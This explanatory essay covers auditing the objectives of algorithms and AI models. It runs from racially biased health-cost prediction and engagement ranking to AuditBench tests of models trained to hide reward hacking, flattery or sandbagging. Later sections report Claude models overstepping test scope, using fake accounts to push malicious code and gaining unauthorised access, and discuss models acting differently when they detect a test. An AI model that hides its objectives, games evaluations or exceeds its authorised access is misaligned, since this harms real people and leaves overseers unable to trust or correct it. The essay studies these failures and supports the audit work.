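Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to most of these steps in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to find patients for programs offering extra nursing and primary care. The algorithm's stated objective was to predict complex health needs. At the hospital it studied, patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for enrolment, while doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

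The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

These errors alone could mean that the algorithm was worse at assessing Black patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues could also see its inputs and training objective, which showed that its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

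Costs were a poor proxy for need because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, $1,801 a year less for the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose each condition leads to $2,000 of care for a patient with good access to doctors and $1,500 for a patient with poor access. A patient with three conditions and good access would then cost $6,000, as would a patient with four conditions and poor access, so even a perfect predictor of costs would give them the same score.

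To test the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
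| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients but found fewer of the most expensive patients. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with costs reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

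The doctors' decisions did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors undid a small part of the bias, but their test gives a p-value of 0.83, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

None of this shows an intent to discriminate. The algorithm did not use race as an input, although that is weak evidence because other inputs can carry much of the same information. Stronger evidence is that costs were the usual target across the industry, including in algorithms from non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies. Costs were also a reasonable choice for a program partly meant to save money.

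The bias seems better described as an oversight than an accident. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, and the developers could have checked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. It is harder to establish what anyone involved considered, because the study did not name the algorithm or its developer, and eight large insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment when Scientific American asked them about the results.

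### Interpreting a written objective

The target a developer writes down is some evidence of what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as a clue to what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, because it may leave out whatever they didn't think of.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The maps she uses for testing contain only dirt, grass and targets, so she doesn't think to penalize lava. If the robot later encounters lava and optimizes her reward as written, it may drive straight in.

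Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in their test environment. Let $r^*$ be the reward that captures what Alice wants and $\tilde r$ the one she writes. Then

$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,V(\tilde r,r^*)\big),$$

where $V(\tilde r,r^*)$ is how well the robot would do by Alice's real standards if it followed her written reward on the test maps. A higher $\beta$ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each reward she might have wanted.

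Suppose Alice either doesn't mind lava or considers driving through it as bad as losing 10 points, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. If her test maps contain no lava, the reward she wrote produces the same behaviour there in either case, so each possibility stays at 50%.

Now suppose the test map has lava across the shortest route, and the robot loses 2 points by going around it. Alice can write a reward that sends the robot through the lava or one that sends it around. With $\beta=1$, there is an 88% chance she would send it through if she didn't mind lava, but only a 0.03% chance if she did. If she does send it through, the probability that she minds lava drops from 50% to about 0.04%. Her failure to penalize lava is therefore strong evidence that she doesn't mind it only when the test map had lava on it.

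In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had robots infer a range of plausible rewards and plan for the worst of them. These robots avoided lava much more reliably than robots that took the written reward literally. They would also avoid anything else unfamiliar, even something good like a pot of gold.

The same reasoning helps to interpret the health algorithm. If its developers were thinking of patients whose spending closely follows their illness, they could have chosen a cost target either to help the sick or to save money. But the training data included Black patients, so anyone using the method would assume that the developers had considered the consequences for them, and would interpret an oversight as indifference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' mistakes is simple and doesn't cover systematic ones.

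### Inferring values from who receives aid

Sometimes an auditor can see who received help but has no written objective. A group may come first because it benefits more or because the policy gives its welfare more weight. Suppose a grant raises welfare by 3 points for each household in one village and by 1 point in another. A policy that weighted everyone's welfare equally would serve the first village first. So would a policy that gave each point twice as much weight in the second village.

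Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a method for separating these explanations. They applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began paying cash to poor households in 1997. In the evaluation, the program started early in 320 randomly chosen villages out of 506, which allowed the researchers to estimate how much different kinds of household gained. They then modelled the value that the policy placed on paying household $i$ as

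$$\Delta S_i = w_i\Big(\sum_j b_j\,\Delta v_{ij} + a\Big).$$

Here $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the household's gain on outcome $j$, such as consumption, child health or school attendance. $b_j$ is the value the policy places on that outcome, $a$ is the value it places on the payment itself, and $w_i$ is the weight it gives to the household. The researchers used a version of the logit formula, which allows for slips in the ranking, to look for the values that best explained how the program had ranked 7,767 households.

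After accounting for indigenous households gaining more from the payments, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that the program gave them about 16% less weight than other households (95% confidence interval: 4% to 20% less). Without that adjustment, the ranking looks as though the program gave indigenous households about 1.8 times the weight of otherwise similar ones.

That result depends on the researchers' assumption that an extra peso matters less to a household that already consumes more. When they counted every peso equally, indigenous households had a higher weight than others, but it was still much smaller than the ranking suggested. The method also requires some characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not how much the policy values it. The researchers used the number of women aged 20 to 34, among others. Without such characteristics, the weights alone could explain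 any ranking.

The estimated weights may also differ from what officials wanted. Björkegren and colleagues point out that officials may have had different beliefs about who would benefit. Officials may also never have chosen the weights, because the program first classified households as poor or not poor by income, then used a statistical formula to approximate that classification from characteristics such as household size and indigenous language. The apparent values could therefore be by-products of predicting poverty, much as the racial gap in health care was a by-product of predicting costs.

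Officials who see these estimates can decide whether they agree with them. If they then keep the policy, it becomes much better evidence of their priorities.

### What a ranking system amplifies

Social media companies also choose what to predict. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of the ranking that February with 806 users in the United States. Each user rated the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed, mixed together in random order.

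The tweets the algorithm selected expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards users' political opponents. They also made users feel worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

Twitter might have wanted angry users, but the same pattern would appear if it wanted only engagement and angry tweets got more of it. An auditor with access to the algorithm's predictions could test this by comparing angry and calm tweets with the same predicted engagement, much as Obermeyer and colleagues tested costs. If the algorithm ranked them equally, it would be giving no weight to anger itself.

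Twitter could have used a different target. Milli and colleagues built an alternative timeline from the tweets that users said they valued most, and it contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, though it may have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Twitter also had a commercial reason to keep ranking by engagement, because in its own experiments the ranked timeline had increased the time people spent on the platform.

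A company that learns of a harmful side effect and keeps optimizing for the same target shows something about its priorities, even if it never wanted the side effect. OpenAI, by contrast, soon withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

### Insecure code and politically sensitive prompts

Intent is especially hard to judge when a system's errors seem to match a government's interests. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025, wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

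CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant phrases such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a religious movement banned in China. Without an added phrase, 19% of responses contained vulnerable code. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, a 43% increase that CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". The model also refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always wrote it.

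The Tibet result is less certain than it looks. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, which gives 250 responses per combination, so the two rates correspond to about 48 and 68 vulnerable programs. If the responses are independent, an increase this large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time, so we would expect one or two among 120 comparisons even if the phrases had no effect. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong. A consistent pattern across these would be much stronger evidence than the single highest rate, but CrowdStrike doesn't give the other rates in its post.

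Another language model judged whether the code was secure, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 responses. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a difference between prompts. But if the judge could tell from the code which group the code was for, its own associations with that group might have created a difference. Human reviewers could check this by rating the code with all references to the group removed.

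CrowdStrike sells security products, and its post ends with an invitation to try them, so it benefits from publicity about the dangers of AI-written code. This is a reason to want an independent replication. Other researchers can attempt one because DeepSeek published the model's weights and CrowdStrike listed the phrases it used.

CrowdStrike ran the model directly, without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the cause must lie in the model itself. The company says it lacks the information to judge what that cause is. It notes that Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and suggests that DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. This training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative qualities, which then affected unrelated work. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when narrow training leads to broader bad behaviour.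 CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code.

Other descriptions of the finding suggest intent more strongly. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) recorded the experiment as an AI incident, and Uren (2025) covered it under the headline *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*. That headline fits the refusals better than the insecure code. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes called the Falun Gong a sensitive group and considered whether helping would break a policy. It would then plan the program in detail and refuse at the last moment. Training the model to avoid certain subjects could easily have produced these refusals, and DeepSeek may well have trained it that way deliberately.

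The insecure code looks more like a side effect than sabotage. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the program exposed secret values and wasn't valid code in the requested language. A saboteur would want a program that ran normally and contained a flaw they knew how to exploit. An auditor could therefore check whether many programs share the same hidden weakness. If the flaws were varied and careless, and the model also did worse at essays or arithmetic for the same groups, a general negative association with those groups would be more likely.

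Testing other groups would also help distinguish a negative association from a deliberate policy. A negative association should also affect code for groups with a bad reputation but no political importance to China, such as convicted fraudsters, while a deliberate policy should follow the government's concerns more closely. CrowdStrike included prompts about the Islamic State, but its post doesn't report those results separately.

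Comparing related models could show when the problem arose. If the base model already wrote worse code for these groups, the cause would be the text it learned from rather than DeepSeek's later training. CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's responses. If the original Llama doesn't show these effects, they probably came from those responses.

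Even that wouldn't show what DeepSeek intended, because a side effect can pass from one model to another in the same way. The company's instructions to its staff and its training data would be better evidence. If the training data included insecure programs written specifically for these groups, that would point strongly to intent. Ordinary political training data with no such programs would support CrowdStrike's explanation.

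## How far can an auditor rely on error patterns?

CrowdStrike's Tibet result was hard to interpret because it was the highest of many comparisons. An auditor can avoid this problem by deciding before the test which explanations to compare and what errors each predicts.

### Planning the test first

Suppose the developer of a screening program says it treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, which implies a cutoff of 20%. An auditor suspects the cutoff is really 30%, which would make a miss only about 2.3 times as bad. The auditor first writes down both objectives and other explanations for the errors that a 30% cutoff would cause. For example, a program with a 20% cutoff would make the same errors if it understated the odds of illness by a factor of about 1.7.

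An auditor who chooses an objective after seeing the results can usually find one that fits them. If 20 wrong objectives each have an independent 5% chance of fitting by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

The next step is to find cases where the rival objectives predict different decisions, which here means patients with a 20% to 30% chance of illness. Suppose a tenth of patients fall in that range. The chance that $n$ random cases include none of them is $0.9^n$, and getting this below 5% requires

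$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} \approx 28.4.$$

The auditor therefore needs 29 random cases for a 95% chance of including at least one that separates the two cutoffs. One such case is enough if the program decides without noise, because a program with a 20% cutoff will flag that patient and one with a 30% cutoff won't. An auditor who can choose the cases needs only one, such as a patient with a 25% chance of illness.

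Noise raises these numbers. If the program departs from its own rule in a fifth of the cases between the two cutoffs, a single case will mislead the auditor 20% of the time. Going by the majority of five cases reduces this to about 6%, and of seven to about 3%. An auditor sampling at random would need 70 patients on average to get seven from the right range. Real audits may need more, because departures are likely to be most common near the program's cutoff, where the two options are almost equally good under its objective.

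The auditor measures the program's beliefs separately. If the program has a 20% cutoff but understates the odds, it will estimate a patient's true 25% chance at about 16%. If the program doesn't report probabilities, the auditor can change one belief or incentive at a time and see which errors go away.

Finally, the auditor fits the cost ratio to one set of cases and tests its predictions on another. The choice of test cases matters because the two cutoffs agree on 90% of random patients. Even the wrong cutoff would correctly predict 90% of a noiseless program's decisions on a random sample, but it would get every decision wrong for patients between the cutoffs.

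### Looking for an objective nobody has named

This procedure works only if the right objective is on the auditor's list. Researchers test how often auditors can come up with it themselves by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking others to look for it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams detected the objective. In a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, access to behaviour alone was not enough to identify sandbagging models. Such exercises are hard to compare because they involve few teams, and nobody can repeat the search after learning the answer.

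Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours were obvious, like flattering every user, while others appeared only in certain situations, like favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

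The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses after each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent could do | Needs the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with the model | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, and read summaries of 50 automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
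| Chat, and push the model's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Chat, and make the model begin its answers with chosen words | No | 51.6% |
| Chat, and make the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, and make the model continue raw text outside a conversation | No | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, a second AI model supplied a wide variety of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools did no better than chatting. Agents that could use raw text didn't try it in two thirds of their investigations.

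The three best tools used only the model's outputs. They often got the model to reveal traces of its training, and didn't rely mainly on inferring an objective from errors. One group of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent that only chatted with these models rarely noticed the favouritism. When an agent instead had a model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated staff from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, depending on the model's training method. An auditor who had only a log of ordinary conversations would have struggled to find it.

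Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models. Half of the models learned it from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time against the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training not to confess. It succeeded 22.2% of the time against the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. For that group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An objective that arose by accident during ordinary training might be even harder to find, because nobody would have written thousands of examples of it.

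### What internals and training data add

Access to internal activity helped with some models. When the models had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with tools that read or changed the model's internals. When they had received the stronger training, those tools made the agent slightly less successful.

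Some gains were much larger than the averages. Models that were sceptical of AI regulation showed it only when a conversation turned to specific laws. By chatting with one such model, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations. It succeeded in 8 with a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable topics, because it could use topics such as government regulation to decide what to ask about. With another tool, which describes internal activity in ordinary language, it succeeded in 14. It succeeded in 15 with each of two of the tools that used only outputs, so it didn't need the model's internals to form the right hypothesis.

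A good clue doesn't always lead to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. Its internals showed activity related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Summaries of test conversations described exactly this behavior, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

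None of the 13 sets of tools included the training data, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much access to that data would have helped. The case of the US health algorithm suggests that it could help a lot. Once Obermeyer and colleagues could see that the developers had trained the algorithm to predict costs, they didn't have to infer its target from the patients the algorithm overlooked.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better. But the benchmark is easier than a real audit in some ways. The agent had ten guesses, and every model had a planted behaviour to find. The success rates therefore don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

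A clean audit can be weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective and audits never raise false alarms. If an audit that detects 22% of hidden objectives finds nothing, the probability that the audited model has one falls only from 10% to about 8%. An audit that detects 87% of them, about the rate the best tool achieved on the easiest group, would lower it to about 1.5%.

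### Systems that recognise a test

The main objection to relying on error patterns is that a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model makes a certain error in 10% of real cases, but recognises nine out of ten tests and avoids the error in those. An auditor would see the error in only 1% of test cases. More tests of the same kind would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure. The inferred objective would describe how the model behaves when it thinks someone is checking.

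A drop in errors doesn't by itself show why a model's behaviour improved. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of the evaluation.

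A model can also make errors because it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the evaluation was misconfigured and they were online. A model that thinks nothing real is at stake may do things that it would otherwise avoid. An auditor who inferred the models' priorities from those four cases could underestimate how much they care about avoiding harm.

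One partial remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations with a new model before its release. OpenAI says this improved its estimates of how often models would misbehave and made the models less likely to recognise that they were being tested. Records of real use are better still, if the operator will share them, because an auditor can compare them with the test results. If the errors on similar cases differ between the two, something about the test is affecting the errors.

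### Errors that almost never happen

Auditors often care most about errors that are too rare to form a pattern. If $n$ independent cases contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate above one in a million therefore takes about 3 million cases without an error.

Developers can search on that scale, but they may miss incidents. Anthropic found the first three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. It had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and it found a fourth incident there in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

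Finding all four incidents again is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Dividing 4 by 481 million would badly understate the risk, because many of those transcripts came from situations where nothing similar could have happened. The relevant total is the number of runs in which a model had the opportunity and a reason to break into something.

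Four incidents are also too few to infer an objective from, and these four aren't independent evidence, because the same partner built all the evaluations and the same kind of mistake put the models online. An auditor could learn more by rebuilding one of the situations safely and running it hundreds of times, with and without the false statement about internet access. But the model may recognize the rebuilt situation as a test. The auditor may also need an old version of the model that outsiders can't get, such as the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 involved in the fourth incident.

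### Changes after the audit

An audit describes the version the auditor tested. The developer may update the model afterwards, and the operator may change its instructions or move the cutoff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own safety argument the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale.

An auditor can keep the most informative cases private and rerun them after each update. If an update changes the decision in 5% of such cases, rerunning 59 of them gives a 95% chance of noticing at least one change, provided the system always gives the same answer to the same case. If its answers vary, the auditor needs to know how often the old version's answers varied, and has to run that version several times while it is still available to find out.

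Testing only the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

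For most of 2026, outside evaluators had only brief access to new models. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR had ten business days with the model, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

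For METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) ran no tests and worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact it but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Limited abilities may be enough reason to call a model safe for now, but they don't show what it would do if it were more capable.

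Access then improved on October 15, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people would work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

Redactions can prevent readers from checking an audit's conclusions. This happened in METR's first high-access assessment, although it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not a model's objective. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could not check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. Much of that evidence also had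 several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work in OpenAI's offices, starting in early December. Transluce's staff will see raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. OpenAI can also request redactions, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

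Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx says the programme falls well short of that promise. Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also says the programme falls short of the promise but considers the evaluators credible and their investigations valuable.

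### Which conclusions that access supports

Different kinds of access answer different questions about an objective.

| What an evaluator can see | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| Decisions on chosen cases | A range for the cost ratio under the tested conditions |
| Stated probabilities and raw reasoning | Whether errors come from misjudged risks or misunderstood instructions |
| Versions saved during training | When a tendency appeared |
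| Training data and rewards | What the developers trained the model to do |
| Transcripts of ordinary use | Whether errors in tests also occur outside them |

The embedded assessments cover most of these rows. METR's first assessment at OpenAI will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including saved versions of the model and records of its behaviour during training. If an unwanted habit appears halfway through the run, METR can look at what OpenAI was rewarding at that point, whereas an outsider with only the finished model would have to guess.

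Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. This resembles writing down rival objectives in advance. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects that companies don't usually make claims precise enough to test, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that good results on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret because training may have taught the models to game them.

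Apollo Research's own pilot at OpenAI avoids part of the first objection by naming four claims, which a team of six will spend four months investigating (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). One claim is that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. Evaluators can investigate this fairly directly because it depends on what OpenAI rewarded. Another is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. One clear attempt would disprove this, but finding none would show only that attempts are rare or that the search missed them.

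The evaluators will find it harder to establish what the company itself wanted. Evidence about that is most likely to come from internal messages, which they can't read, and from conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish anything based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.
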